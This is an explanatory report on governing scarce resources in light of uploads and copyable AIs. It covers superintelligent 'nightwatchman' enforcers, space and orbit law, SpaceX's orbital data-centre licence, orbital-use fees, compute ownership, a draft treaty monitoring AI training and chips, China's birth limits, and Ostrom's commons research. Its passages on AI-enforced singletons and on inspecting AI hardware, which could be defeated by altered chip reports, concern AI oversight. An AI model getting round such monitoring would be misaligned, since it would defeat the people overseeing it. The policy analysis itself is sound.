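People on Earth could not punish a theft in another galaxy for millions of years. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) concludes that the police would have to travel with the colonists. Every probe would carry a superintelligent "nightwatchman", named after the philosopher Robert Nozick's term for a state that only protects people from force, theft and fraud. It would remain stronger than anyone in its star system and prevent ships from leaving without a copy of it. It would let colonists live as they liked, except that it would stop them from seizing other people's stars, endangering the whole universe or creating suffering on an enormous scale.

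This would be a singleton in Bostrom's sense even without a capital or a ruler, because the nightwatchmen would together enforce one code everywhere and no colonist could overthrow them.

Peterson and her co-authors reach a similar conclusion. They would protect property with an "active shield", a network of automatic defences that watch one another and stop any that malfunction. They hope to avoid a central ruler by publishing the design and having all parties deploy it at the same time, but they say the network would hold "an effective monopoly of force". They also admit that whoever finished building it first might attack, or that others might attack because they feared this, and they see no simple answer. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* would try to solve this problem by putting a single enforcer at the centre of a treaty between the United States and China.

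Strong defences might make enforcers unnecessary for inhabited stars, but they would not protect a title to an empty star. On Inheritance Day nearly every title would be to an empty star, so somebody would have to stop other people's ships from leaving or intercept them when they arrived.

Such a singleton would have far less to decide than Bostrom's, which would set separate taxes for different kinds of mind. But its duties could easily grow. To prevent extreme suffering, a nightwatchman would have to know which programs contained minds and how they felt, so it would have to inspect private computers as closely as a Sysop enforcing a minimum endowment. Forethought also suggests that it might collect taxes for public goods and accept changes to its code after a vote by everyone. If copies could vote, a large enough family of them could rewrite the property laws.

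It would also have to be extremely reliable. If 10²² star systems each had their own nightwatchman and failures were independent, each could have at most about a 1 in 10²⁴ chance of ever failing to keep the chance of even one failure below 1%. Identical machines would not fail independently, because one hidden bug could disable them all. Varied designs would avoid that danger, but each extra design could have its own flaw. Forethought acknowledges this trade-off and the risk of locking in a bad code, and suggests switching the nightwatchmen off once the expansion of the universe has separated the galaxies. It says it would probably oppose the plan without strong guarantees that the nightwatchmen would enforce only the narrow code.

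## Orbits, the Moon and computing hardware under present rules

No single authority of this kind exists today. Governments manage space through a few treaties and their own licensing laws, and a United Nations agency registers the radio frequencies that satellites use. Computing hardware mostly belongs to whoever buys it. Nobody wrote these rules for uploads, but they already cover resources that many parties want and nobody owns, such as the ice at the Moon's poles and the orbits a few hundred kilometres above the Earth.

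### Who may own the Moon

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 is the basic law of space. More than 100 countries have joined it, including the United States, Russia and China. Article I leaves every country free to explore and use space. Article II rules out "national appropriation by claim of sovereignty, by means of use or occupation". A country could therefore keep a base on the Moon for a century without gaining any right to the ground beneath it, although it would still own the base. Article VI makes each government responsible for what its companies do in space and requires it to authorise and supervise them.

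The treaty leaves open whether someone who digs up lunar ice owns it. The Moon Agreement of 1979 goes further: it declares the Moon and its natural resources the common heritage of mankind, and bars any country, company or person from owning those resources while they are still in place. The same rules cover the other bodies in the solar system, except the Earth. Article 2, as printed in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Moon Agreement Text*, also requires parties to act with due regard to one another's interests.

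Parties to the agreement also promise to set up an international regime when mining is about to become feasible. It would develop the resources in an orderly way, manage them rationally and share the benefits equitably, with special consideration for developing countries and countries that had contributed to exploration. The regime would be the closest thing in present law to the authority that allocates matter in Bostrom's or Yudkowsky's schemes.

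Nobody has set the regime up. Fewer than 20 countries belong to the agreement, and the United States, Russia and China are not among them. Saudi Arabia joined in 2012 and left in 2024. Fukushima and Akiyama (2026), in *Why the Moon Agreement was Adopted Despite Major States’ Opposition?*, examined the United Nations negotiating records and found that the articles on common heritage and the future regime were among the main points of contention. Companies also feared they would have no secure property rights. That fear seems reasonable, because the agreement does not define an equitable share. A mining company would have to spend billions before it knew how much of the ice it mined it could keep.

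Several countries have since answered the question in national law. A 2015 United States law allows American citizens to own and sell what they extract from an asteroid or the Moon, but disclaims sovereignty over these bodies. Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have passed similar laws. More than 50 countries have signed the Artemis Accords, a non-binding set of principles led by the United States, which hold that extracting resources is not in itself national appropriation.

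Defenders of these laws compare mining to fishing on the high seas, where a crew owns its catch without owning the ocean. The comparison works as a reading of the treaty, but it is not very reassuring as policy. The laws give miners title to what they extract but do nothing to stop them from racing to extract it, as with the ice near the station.

The Artemis Accords might slow it a little through "safety zones", areas around a site where operators tell others what they are doing to avoid interference. But only a few craters near the Moon's poles are likely to have both good ice and sunlit ground nearby. The first operator to reach one would draw the zone around it, which could in practice keep everyone else out.

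### How an operator gets an orbit

The rules for orbits are more developed, because satellites need radio frequencies and two operators using the same frequency can ruin each other's signals. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, treats frequencies and orbits as limited natural resources to which all countries should have equitable access.

A company must apply to the ITU through its government, which files a description of the planned satellites and their frequencies. The ITU publishes the filing. Other governments can then object that the new system would interfere with theirs, and the later applicant usually has to work around the earlier one. Once the governments have settled this, the ITU enters the frequencies in its master register. The operator must start using them within seven years of the first filing. Under rules adopted in 2019, a large constellation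 in low orbit must then have 10% of its satellites in place within another two years, half within five and all within seven. If the operator falls short, the ITU reduces the size of the registered constellation.

Satellites about 36,000 kilometres above the equator stay over the same point on the Earth, so a position there is valuable and easy to define. For some services, the ITU reserves a position and frequencies in this orbit for each member country, whether or not it has any satellites. This resembles Inheritance Day, with shares for countries instead of people. Low orbits have no such reserve, and those who file early have a large advantage.

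SpaceX has used that advantage more than anyone else. TechRadar's *FCC clears SpaceX's 1-million-satellite Starmind constellation* puts the number of working satellites at about 17,000 in November 2026. Starlink, SpaceX's internet network, then had just over 11,000, according to a Reuters count in IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump's FCC Clears Elon Musk's Million-Satellite Plan Despite Concerns Over Collisions* (2026). That is about 65% of the total. The share is approximate because the European Space Agency had already counted 16,910 satellites in February, when, according to Broadband Breakfast's *SpaceX Seeks FCC Approval For One Million Satellites in Space* (2026), about 9,400 Starlink satellites were working.

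### Data centres in orbit

On 30 January 2026, SpaceX asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses the radios on American satellites, for permission to launch up to a million more satellites. Each would carry computers for AI, run on sunlight, orbit between 500 and 2,000 kilometres up and communicate mainly by laser. The FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026) quotes the company calling the plan a first step towards a civilisation that "can harness the Sun's full power". A few weeks earlier, the FCC's *Authorization and Order* (2026) had limited SpaceX's second generation of Starlink satellites to 15,000 for the time being.

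Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's space company, applied in March for 51,600 satellites. Broadband Breakfast's *Blue Origin Submits Satellite Application for Space-Based Data Centers* (2026) quotes an analyst at the research firm Gartner who thinks such projects are uneconomical because launches are too expensive and computers are hard to cool in a vacuum. IEEE ComSoc's *SpaceX FCC filing to launch up to 1M LEO satellites* mentions a Chinese filing with the ITU for about 200,000 satellites. If all three built everything they have asked for, SpaceX would own about 80% of all satellites.

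The FCC received over 1,500 public comments on SpaceX's application, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX Receives Government Approval to Launch Space Data Centers* (2026). Amazon, the satellite company Viasat and the American Astronomical Society asked the agency to reject the application, raising concerns including collisions and satellites that fail to leave orbit when they stop working. In reply, SpaceX promised to test satellites at lower altitudes before raising them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* (2026).

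The FCC approved the plan on 25 November, with conditions, while Blue Origin was still waiting for an answer. It allowed orbits only up to 1,002 kilometres and accepted SpaceX's debris plan only for those below 600. SpaceX must submit another plan before it goes higher. It had asked for an exemption from all deployment deadlines, but the FCC set four:

| Deadline | Satellites in operation | Years after approval |
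|---|---|---|
| November 2033 | 1 | 7 |
| November 2035 | 100,000 | 9 |
| November 2038 | 500,000 | 12 |
| November 2040 | 1,000,000 | 14 |

These match the ITU's intervals. In the final two years, SpaceX would have to add about 685 satellites a day, even if none of the others needed replacing. Crisolago's *Amazon tried to kill Musk’s plan for 1 million AI satellites* reports that Amazon told the FCC the whole project would take more than 220 years. CBS News' *SpaceX gets FCC approval for 1 million satellites to build data centers* reports that SpaceX expects to launch the first satellites as early as 2028.

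If SpaceX spread a million satellites evenly between altitudes of 500 and 1,000 kilometres, each would have about 320,000 cubic kilometres to itself, or a cube 68 kilometres across. But a satellite at that height travels at about 7.5 kilometres a second and would cross the cube in nine seconds, so operators would constantly have to track satellites and avoid collisions.

Crowding could also become a way to claim territory. Peter Plavchan, an astronomer at George Mason University, pointed out that someone could mass-produce small, cheap satellites and fill every useful orbit close to capacity, leaving no room for anyone else. Each satellite would be a lawful use of space, and although Article II forbids appropriation by occupation, it has no rule for when a very large fleet becomes an occupation.

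Planned satellites can constrain other operators even before they are built. Amazon complained that every other operator would have to plan around a constellation "that may never exist". The FCC used to discourage speculative applications by requiring operators to post a bond, which they lost if they failed to launch. In July 2026 it adopted rules that remove the bond for many systems, including large constellations that apply separately instead of in a joint round with competitors, according to National Law Review's *FCC Space Modernization Series (Part 1)* (2026).

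Deadlines are the main safeguard left, and the FCC does not always enforce them strictly. Under the rules, SpaceX would lose its authorisation if it missed one. But when Amazon was about to miss a July 2026 deadline to have 1,616 internet satellites in orbit, the FCC let it keep its licence. Stan (2026), in *FCC gives Amazon Leo more time on satellite deployment*, reports that Amazon instead lost its priority in the use of radio frequencies until March 2028, and that SpaceX had opposed the extension. There are good reasons to be lenient with a company that has already built hundreds of satellites, but a company that can expect an extension has less reason to give up orbits it isn't using.

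The FCC regulates communications, and its power over satellites comes from their radios. The licence deals mostly with backup radio links, since lasers would carry nearly all the data. The FCC dismissed objections on subjects outside its authority. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Plan for 1 Million Satellites Could Waste Taxpayer Dollars* (2026) reports that the American Astronomical Society had argued that no other licensing agency could address its concerns about telescopes. The society also objected that the licence did not formally require SpaceX to coordinate with astronomers, but the FCC thought the company's promise to do so was enough. People in other countries had even less say, although the satellites would pass over them too.

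### What a crowded orbit costs

Charging for the use of orbits might work better than fixing the number of satellites. The economists Akhil Rao, Matthew Burgess and Daniel Kaffine (2020) calculated what the price should be in *Orbital-use fees could more than quadruple the value of the space industry*. In their model, satellites and debris collide, each collision creates more debris, and the thin upper atmosphere slowly drags some of it down. Companies keep launching as long as they expect a new satellite to be profitable.

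A simplified version shows why they launch too many. Suppose a satellite costs c, earns p a year and has a yearly chance q of destruction in a collision, and investors could earn a return r elsewhere. Ignoring wear and changes in price, companies stop launching when

p = (r + q)c

Suppose a satellite costs $10 million and earns $1.5 million a year, r is 10%, and the collision risk rises by one percentage point for every 10,000 satellites. These numbers are invented.

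| Satellites | Yearly risk of collision | Profit per satellite | Profit of the whole industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | $400,000 | $4 billion |
| 25,000 | 2.5% | $250,000 | $6.25 billion |
| 40,000 | 4% | $100,000 | $4 billion |
| 50,000 | 5% | 0 | 0 |

The industry does best with 25,000 satellites, but at that point a newcomer can still make $250,000 a year by adding one more. The new satellite raises the risk to all the others, which costs their owners about $10 a year per satellite, or $250,000 in total. The newcomer ignores this cost because other people bear it. So companies keep launching until there are 50,000 satellites and nobody makes a profit beyond the ordinary return on investment. A yearly fee of $250,000 per satellite would stop them at 25,000.

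In the full model, the best fee rises by 14% a year and reaches about $235,000 per satellite per year in 2040. Rao and his co-authors estimate that charging it would raise the long-run value of the industry in 2040 from around $600 billion to around $3 trillion. They also find that removing debris is no substitute for the fee and can make matters worse, because cleaner orbits attract more launches.

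All the countries that launch satellites would have to agree to charge the same fee for the same risk of collision, or operators would move to whichever country charged least. Each country could collect the fee from its own operators and keep the money, so the agreement wouldn't need a world treasury. Governments already have the legal power to do this, because the Outer Space Treaty requires them to supervise their companies. But a country outside the agreement would benefit from everyone else's restraint while its own companies paid nothing.

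The model suits an industry of many small operators better than the one that now exists. In the simplified version, an operator with 65% of the 25,000 satellites would bear about $162,500 of the $250,000 in damage from each new one, so a fee of about $87,500 would be enough to make it take the whole cost into account. If it owned every satellite and could keep others out, it would choose 25,000 without any fee. This is the usual argument for putting a commons under one owner, and the usual drawback is that the owner could then charge its customers whatever it liked.

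The fee also doesn't address some of the concerns of SpaceX's opponents. It covers the damage that satellites do to one another, but not the damage to astronomy or the atmosphere, and it wouldn't stop one rich company from buying up most of the room in orbit. At $235,000 per satellite, a company with a million satellites would owe $235 billion a year, though the right fee would depend on the satellites' altitude and how well they avoided collisions.

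### Who owns the computers

Nearly every AI chip has an owner, so computing hardware on the ground is not a commons. The danger is that a few owners might end up with most of it. *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that the four companies planned to invest 77% more than the year before, mainly because of AI. Amazon later raised its own plan to about $220 billion (*Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year*, Fortune, 2026), which is less than a third of the four companies' total.

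Spending is only a rough guide to ownership, because the totals include warehouses and other equipment, and cloud companies rent much of their computing capacity to others. In September, *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity*, from the research group Epoch AI (2026), put Colossus 2 first among sites in operation, at about 946 megawatts. The site belongs to SpaceX's AI business, so SpaceX has both the largest satellite fleet and the largest operating AI data centre.

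No single company has a monopoly on cloud computing. If Amazon refused to rent computers to someone, she could go to Microsoft or Google, but a monopolist could leave her with nowhere else to go. This would matter even more for an upload than for a human, because an upload needs a computer to run. One owner of all compute could charge uploads everything they earned beyond subsistence. If there were four owners, uploads could look for a better offer, as long as the four didn't agree on prices. A company's market share therefore matters less than whether its rivals can expand, which depends on their access to chips, electricity and sites for data centers.

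Orbital data centres could quickly change the shares of computing power. If each SpaceX satellite ran 100 kilowatts of computers, a million of them would use 100 gigawatts, over 100 times as much as Colossus 2. This would give SpaceX an enormous lead, but not a monopoly if rivals could launch their own satellites. If SpaceX had also filled the good orbits and owned the only cheap rockets, it might gain a monopoly, by a smaller version of the route Davidson describes for countries.

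### A treaty on AI hardware

No international body limits how much computing hardware anyone may own or what they may run on it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute, has drafted a treaty that would. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is meant to stop anyone from building a superintelligence before people know how to do it safely. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training an AI with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and inspectors would monitor training that uses between 10²² and 10²⁴. The parties could change both figures.

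To enforce this, the coalition would keep track of AI chips. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to keep it in a declared facility, where inspectors could check its use. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, 16 of them would take about 18 days to reach the lower threshold and about five years to reach the upper one. Someone with a small hidden cluster could therefore train a modest AI in secret, but would need years to train a large one.

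One objection is that counting operations will become a worse measure as methods improve. If researchers needed only a third as many operations each year to get the same result, then after five years 10²⁴ operations would achieve as much as 2.4 × 10²⁶ do now. The draft therefore restricts research too, including research that would make violations harder to detect, and relies on interviews and whistleblowers to check compliance. This closes the gap but has a serious drawback. Inspectors who could otherwise just count chips have to decide which ideas are dangerous and question people about them.

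Data centres in orbit would also be hard to inspect, because inspectors cannot easily visit a satellite. A million satellites would be hard to hide, since anyone with a good telescope could count them, and their chips would have to come from factories that the coalition could watch. But inspectors would probably have to rely on the chips' own reports of what they were doing, and trust that nobody had altered them.

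The treaty would also do little about copying, which is the main concern here. Copying an existing upload or finished AI takes no more training, so a limit on training does not limit the number of copies. The register of chips would be more useful, because an authority could use it to find out where most of the hardware was and who controlled it. As with the Sysop, the authority could then limit each owner's total compute but could not count the minds running on the hardware.

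*Keep the Future Human* (2023) comes closer to what such an authority would need. It proposes an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, to oversee both the training and the running of AIs. Hardware would report its use directly to the agency, and member countries would agree on limits and make them law. Members would also restrict other countries' access to advanced chips to press them to join. If the limit for each system were 10²⁰ operations a second and an upload needed 10¹⁵, a single system could run 100,000 uploads, so an agency that wanted to limit the population would also have to limit the number of systems.

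Such pressure works only while a few countries control chip production and want limits. For now, the United States government is encouraging companies to build more. When the FCC approved SpaceX's million satellites, its chairman, Brendan Carr, said that America was leading the world into "the era of super intelligence".

### Powers that nobody holds

Taken together, these institutions have some of a singleton's powers but leave large gaps.

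| Power | Orbits | Moon and asteroids | AI hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding who may use the resource | National licences, with radio filings at the ITU | National licences, but no agreed way to divide sites | Owners decide, within national law |
| Charging for harm to other users | Proposed by Rao and his co-authors | Nobody | National taxes at most |
| Sharing the benefits | Reserved positions for each country in one high orbit | Promised by the Moon Agreement | National taxes and welfare |
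| International inspection | Tracking from the ground | Visits to one another's bases under the Outer Space Treaty | Proposed in draft treaties |

None of these institutions can force a powerful country to obey. The Outer Space Treaty lets any party leave with a year's notice, and the ITU can change its register but cannot switch off a transmitter. Unlike a singleton, they depend on the continued consent of governments.

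Present rules work best where breaking them hurts the person who breaks them. A satellite operator who ignores ITU rules risks jamming its own signals as well as other operators', so even rival powers have a reason to cooperate. Debris is harder to control because an operator bears only part of the cost of a collision. Lunar ice is harder still to protect, since a company that takes it all loses nothing by leaving none for others. Someone who makes a million copies of herself to compete for other people's jobs may also benefit, and no present institution would require her to ask permission to run them on computers she owned.

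## Limits on births and shared resources in human societies

China limited human births for decades, and farmers in many countries have shared water and pasture for centuries without using them up. In *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), the biologist Garrett Hardin argued that births and grazing pose the same problem and that both need limits backed by force.

### Hardin's pasture

The pasture argument predates Hardin's version. According to Econlib's *Tragedy of the Commons*, the political economist William Forster Lloyd asked in 1832 why the cattle on English commons were "so puny and stunted". He answered that a herder who adds an animal to a full pasture keeps all the gain from it, while all the herders share the damage.

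Suppose ten herders share a pasture that is already full. An extra animal earns its owner $100 a year but eats grass that the other animals need, which costs the herders $300 in total, or $30 each. The owner gains $70 overall, and each of the other nine loses $30.

| Other herders who add an animal | Change in a herder's income if she adds none | Change if she adds one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +$70 |
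| 5 | −$150 | −$80 |
| 9 | −$270 | −$200 |

Each of the ten herders is $70 better off if she adds an animal, whatever the others do. But if all ten add one, each ends up $200 poorer than if none had.

If the herders agree on a fine of $80 for each extra animal, adding one would leave its owner $10 worse off, so nobody adds any and nobody pays. All ten would vote for the fine, although it applies to them too. Hardin called this "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon by the majority of the people affected". He had in mind ordinary measures such as taxes and parking meters. The orbital fee that Rao and his co-authors propose works the same way.

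Hardin then applied the argument to population. He thought the public would have no reason to limit births if parents had to feed their children entirely from their own resources. But in a welfare state, everyone helps to feed every child, so parents pass on part of the cost. Hardin concluded that a society cannot both let people have as many children as they like and give every child an equal claim on common resources. Shulman and Bostrom see the same conflict in a society that pays every copy an equal income.

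Garrett Hardin did not think that appeals to conscience would limit births. People who responded to them would have fewer children than those who ignored them, so each generation would contain fewer people who respond. Hanson makes the same argument about uploads, but it is weaker for humans because children often disagree with their parents. Suppose 1% of couples have six children each and the rest have two. If all children follow their parents' example, large families will make up 45% of the population after four generations, or about a century. If half of the children from large families choose to have small ones, large families will make up only about 4%.

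Hardin's argument is weakest where it moves from cattle to children. A herder profits from an extra cow, but parents provide much of the money and years of work that a child requires. Children also grow up to work and pay taxes, which benefits people outside the family. Whether an extra birth harms everyone else therefore depends on the country and the time, and governments with ageing populations now pay people to have children.

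Hardin also recognised that somebody would have to watch the officials who enforced the limits. He said that finding ways to keep them honest was a great challenge, which he left to others.

### China's birth limits

China ran the largest program of central birth limits. In 1970 its women were having about six children each. Under a campaign called "Later, Longer, Fewer", officials pressed couples to marry later, wait longer between births and have fewer children. Fertility fell to about 2.75 children per woman by the end of the decade. In 1980 the government told most couples to have only one child.

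China's one-child policy had many exceptions. From the mid-1980s, rural couples in most provinces could have a second child if their first was a girl, and members of ethnic minorities could often have two or more. Couples needed official permission before a birth. Local officials who missed their targets could lose a promotion.

Parents who broke the rules faced fines that could be several times their yearly income, and state employees could lose their jobs. Officials also forced many women to have abortions or be sterilised. Doctors carried out about 21 million sterilisations and 14 million abortions in 1983 alone, though not all were forced. In 2012, officials in Shaanxi province forced a woman to have an abortion seven months into her pregnancy because her family had not paid a fine of 40,000 yuan.

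Children suffered when their parents broke the birth limits. Many parents who could not pay the fine never registered the child, who then had trouble attending school, seeing a doctor or buying a train ticket. The 2010 census found about 13 million people without registration, many of them born in violation of the limits.

The number of births these limits prevented is hard to estimate. Chinese officials claim that the one-child policy averted about 400 million births, but many scholars reject that figure, as Hvistendahl (2017) reports in *Analysis of China’s one-child policy sparks uproar*. Checking it requires estimating how many children Chinese women would have had without the limits, which nobody could observe.

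*The Astonishing Population Averted by China's Birth Restrictions* (Goodkind, 2017) estimates how many more people China would have had without the restrictions, based on fertility declines in other countries. The estimate covers the whole programme from 1971, including the campaign before the one-child policy. If Chinese fertility had fallen as it did in Vietnam, China would have had 360 million more people in 2015. This comparison may understate the effect, because Vietnam had its own two-child programme. Using a group of 16 countries instead raises the figure to 520 million, of which Goodkind attributes 400 million to the one-child policy.

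The paper caused an uproar, and some demographers asked the journal to withdraw it. According to CEPAR's *Analysis of China’s one-child policy sparks uproar*, the demographer Zhongwei Zhao objected that Goodkind had not adequately separated the effects of the limits from those of China's social and economic changes. The objection is serious because incomes and education rose much faster in China than in most other countries, and both usually reduce family size. Another statistical comparison implies that China would have had 70 million fewer people without the one-child limits. That is hard to believe, but it shows how much the answer depends on which countries China is compared with.

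Part of the disagreement is about whether to count descendants, since a prevented birth also prevents that person's children and grandchildren. If women have 1.5 children each and half of all children are girls, every missing person leads to 0.75 missing people in the next generation, about 0.56 in the one after that, and so on. The total, including the first person, approaches four for each birth that officials prevented. Goodkind projects that his estimates will double by 2060, mostly because of these missing descendants.

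The limits probably prevented many births, especially in the 1970s and 1980s, but the one-child policy alone probably prevented far fewer than 400 million. More than half of the fall in fertility had already happened by 1980.

The harms of China's birth limits are clearer. Many couples who could have only one or two children made sure they had a boy, usually by aborting girls. By 2004, about 121 boys were born for every 100 girls, when the normal ratio is about 106. The limits were not the only cause, since South Korea also had far too few girls around 1990 with no legal limit on births. Low fertility has also made China's population age rapidly, and about 22% of its people were 60 or older by the end of 2024.

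Births barely recovered when China relaxed its limits. It allowed all couples to have two children from January 2016 and three from 2021. The National Bureau of Statistics recorded almost 18 million births in 2016, slightly more than the year before, but only 15.2 million in 2018. There were 9.5 million in 2024 and 7.9 million in 2025, when the government began paying parents 3,600 yuan a year for each child under three.

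By the time the policy ended, most couples did not want the extra children it had forbidden. It may still have had a significant effect in the 1980s, when many rural families did want them. Growing up in a country of small families may also have changed what people want. The government found it much easier to prevent births than to encourage them.

### Permits to have children

In *The Meaning of the Twentieth Century* (1964), the economist Kenneth Boulding proposed a less rigid limit. Every girl approaching adulthood would receive certificates for about 2.2 children, enough to keep the population constant. Each certificate would cover a tenth of a child, so a woman would need ten to have one legal child. People who wanted large families could buy certificates from people who wanted few children or none. The government would fix the total number of births without deciding how many each couple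 had.

*Population policy through tradable procreation entitlements* (de la Croix and Gosseries, 2009) models who would gain if permits to have children could be bought and sold. The permits benefit the rich when they are cheap, but benefit the poor when they are expensive enough. This result bears on the obvious objection that rich people would buy up the right to have children.

A hypothetical example can show how this happens. Ten poor families start out wanting more children than ten rich ones do.

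| | Loose limit | Tight limit |
|---|---|---|
| Permits given to each family | 2 | 1 |
| Price of a permit | $1,000 | $40,000 |
| Children in the ten poor families | 25 | 6 |
| Children in the ten rich families | 15 | 14 |
| Money that changes hands | The poor pay the rich $5,000 | The rich pay the poor $160,000 |

Poor families buy five permits from rich ones under the loose limit. Under the tight limit, permits are so expensive relative to a poor family's income that four of the ten poor families sell their only one. Those four receive $40,000 each, but the ten poor families have only six children between them.

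A scheme of tradable birth permits can make poor people richer while leaving many of them childless. De la Croix and Gosseries conclude that permits need not increase inequality, which is right about money. But a couple who wanted a child and sold their permit to pay the rent might not feel better off.

Permits could also raise the number of births. The government would set a target, and couples who had fewer children would have to buy exemptions from couples who had more. De la Croix and Gosseries find that this would benefit the poor, who have more children in their model. It would also lower the average education of the next generation, while limiting births would raise it.

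They also consider a worldwide scheme. If each country's allocation depended on its current number of births, countries with high birth rates would receive the most permits. Many of these countries are poor and could sell permits to richer ones. But the scheme would need an authority that could stop a country from exceeding its allocation. Every government would also have to decide how to treat children born without a permit, a problem China handled badly when it left some children unregistered.

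### Farmers who made their own rules

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom spent much of her career showing that Hardin's tragedy is avoidable. In *Common-Pool Resources and Institutions*, Ostrom (2002) explains that the tragedy assumes anyone can use the resource, the users never talk to one another, and none of them tries to change the rules. She accepts that people usually overuse a resource under these conditions. But many herders, fishers and farmers know one another and have made rules that work.

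One of her examples is irrigation in Nepal, where most farmers own less than a hectare. Many have long had the authority to build canals, share out the water and punish those who take too much. Government agencies run other systems, often with foreign money and modern engineering. The farmers' own dams may be made of only mud, trees and stones.

Wai Fung Lam compared 150 irrigation systems, some governed by farmers and others by officials, on the condition of their canals, their water supply in different seasons and the size of their harvests. The farmer-governed systems did significantly better on all three, even after he allowed for differences in size, terrain and the number of farmers. Who governed a system explained more of the variation than anything else he measured. Farmers might have kept control of the places that were easiest to manage, in ways his figures missed, but the result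 is still strong evidence against assuming that officials will do better.

Ostrom does not claim that users always succeed. In her account, each compares what she gets under the old rules with what she expects under new ones, and has to subtract three costs. Let D be her expected gain, C₁ the cost of negotiating the rules, C₂ the short-term cost of changing her habits and C₃ the long-term cost of monitoring. She supports the change only if

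D > C₁ + C₂ + C₃

Suppose a farmer expects to gain $500 from new rules, and her costs are $100, $150 and $200. She comes out $50 ahead, so she agrees to them. If the canal were longer and her share of the monitoring cost $300, she would refuse. A group can adopt new rules once enough members gain, which means a majority if it decides by majority vote. Ostrom warns that the winners may then impose losses on everyone else.

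Many of the conditions she considers favourable reduce these costs. It helps if the resource is small enough for users to know its boundaries, its condition is easy to judge and its supply is fairly predictable. It also helps if users depend on it for their living, trust one another and can make rules without officials overturning them. People who care little about a resource's future may use it up and move on to another, as Hanson's colonists do.

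In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom described what long-lasting arrangements for managing shared resources had in common. It was clear who could use the resource, the rules suited local conditions, and most users had a say in changing them. The people who checked for cheating were users or answered to the users, and penalties began small and grew with repeated offences. Disputes were cheap to settle, and governments respected the users' right to organise. Where a resource was large, small groups managed their own parts of it within larger organisations.

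Ostrom notes that in most modern economies, users rarely govern a resource entirely by themselves. Courts and officials can help by providing accurate information, settling conflicts between groups and backing up local enforcement. In *Beyond Markets and States*, she argues against treating the market and the state as the only two choices.

### Eight people and a common pool

Field studies cannot easily separate the effects of talking, watching and punishing, so Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) studied them in a laboratory. In *Covenants with and without a Sword*, they tested agreements without penalties, penalties without agreements, and both together. They were questioning the assumption, which goes back to Thomas Hobbes, that people cannot keep promises against strong temptation unless an outside authority enforces them.

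Eight people each received 10 or 25 tokens in every round. They could invest tokens in a safe activity with a fixed return or in a common pool, whose return per token fell as the group invested more in it. They made their choices anonymously and usually earned between $15 and $25.

The pool's profit over the safe activity was proportional to

18X − X²/4

where X is the total number of tokens in the pool. The profit is highest at 36 tokens. But each player receives a share of it in proportion to the tokens she invests, so a player who has put in x tokens gains by adding more until

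18 − X/4 − x/4 = 0

If all eight do this, each invests 8 tokens, so the total, X, is 64, and they earn only about 39% of the highest possible profit. When the total exceeds 72 tokens, the pool pays less than the safe activity.

Players who could not talk did even worse on average than this prediction. Those with 10 tokens made 34% of the possible profit and those with 25 made 21%. With 25 tokens each, the group could invest up to 200 and do much more damage. Ostrom compares the two versions to farmers cutting down a forest with handsaws and with chainsaws.

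In some versions the players could meet and talk, but nobody enforced what they agreed. In others they could pay a fee to fine another player, whom they knew only by a number. Ostrom gives the following averages for players with 25 tokens, taken from the same three researchers' 1994 book on the experiments.

| What the players could do | Share of the possible profit | After subtracting fees and fines |
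|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor fine | 21% | – |
| Talk once | 55% | – |
| Talk before every round | 73% | – |
| Fine one another without talking | 37% | 9% |
| Talk once, with fines that the experimenters introduced | 85% | 67% |
| Talk, then vote to introduce fines | 93% | 90% |

Talking worked surprisingly well, though economists often dismiss it as "cheap talk". Players with 10 tokens who could talk repeatedly reached 99%. When a different experimenter told players which investment was best for the group, it affected only the next round, so the players who talked were not simply learning the right answer from one another. Ostrom thinks that talking also let players make promises, build trust and scold cheaters, even when they did not know who had cheated.

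Fines were almost useless when players couldn't talk to each other. Players punished too much, sometimes apparently in revenge, and the fines cost more than they gained. Among players who had discussed a plan and voted for fines, only 4% of decisions broke the agreement, compared with 25% among players who talked once and had no fines. But the groups with fines had chosen them, so they may have been unusually cooperative to begin with.

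Mestelman (2014), in *Appropriate from a Common Pool Resource*, notes that most later experiments in this line used the smaller endowments, with which talking produces almost perfect results. With the larger endowments, he puts the figure at only about 60%. We therefore have the least evidence about the players who can do the most damage, who are also the ones most like an upload able to copy herself.

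### From births to copies

Hardin wrote when world population was growing at about 2% a year, close to its fastest rate ever. Women then had about five children on average, compared with about 2.2 now. Fertility fell in many countries that never restricted births. In Brazil, for example, it fell from about six children per woman in 1960 to about 1.6 today. Better contraception, more education for girls, lower child mortality and the rising cost of raising a child all contributed.

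This record is a strong argument against coercive limits on human births, but a weak one against limits on copying uploads and AIs. Schooling and careers lead people to have fewer children partly because a child takes years of care, whereas a copy would need none and could start work at once. Human populations also grew slowly enough for governments to spend decades seeing whether fertility would fall by itself, and copying would not give them that time.

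Copying might also make permits very valuable. Children usually cost their parents money, but a copy of the lawyer in the earlier example would earn $70,000 a year more than her minimum. At an interest rate of 5%, a lender could pay up to $1.4 million for a permanent permit to make that copy. Anyone who received permits and sold them early could become rich. But every hidden copy would save its maker the same $1.4 million, which would be a strong incentive to cheat.

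China's officials missed millions of births, even though pregnancies last nine months and neighbours could see them. An authority that limited the copying of uploads and AIs would have only minutes to notice a copy being made, and would need to inspect computers instead of bodies. It could at least avoid forced surgery by refusing hardware to anyone without a permit. But once an illegal copy was running, deleting it might be killing a person, and letting it run would reward whoever made it.

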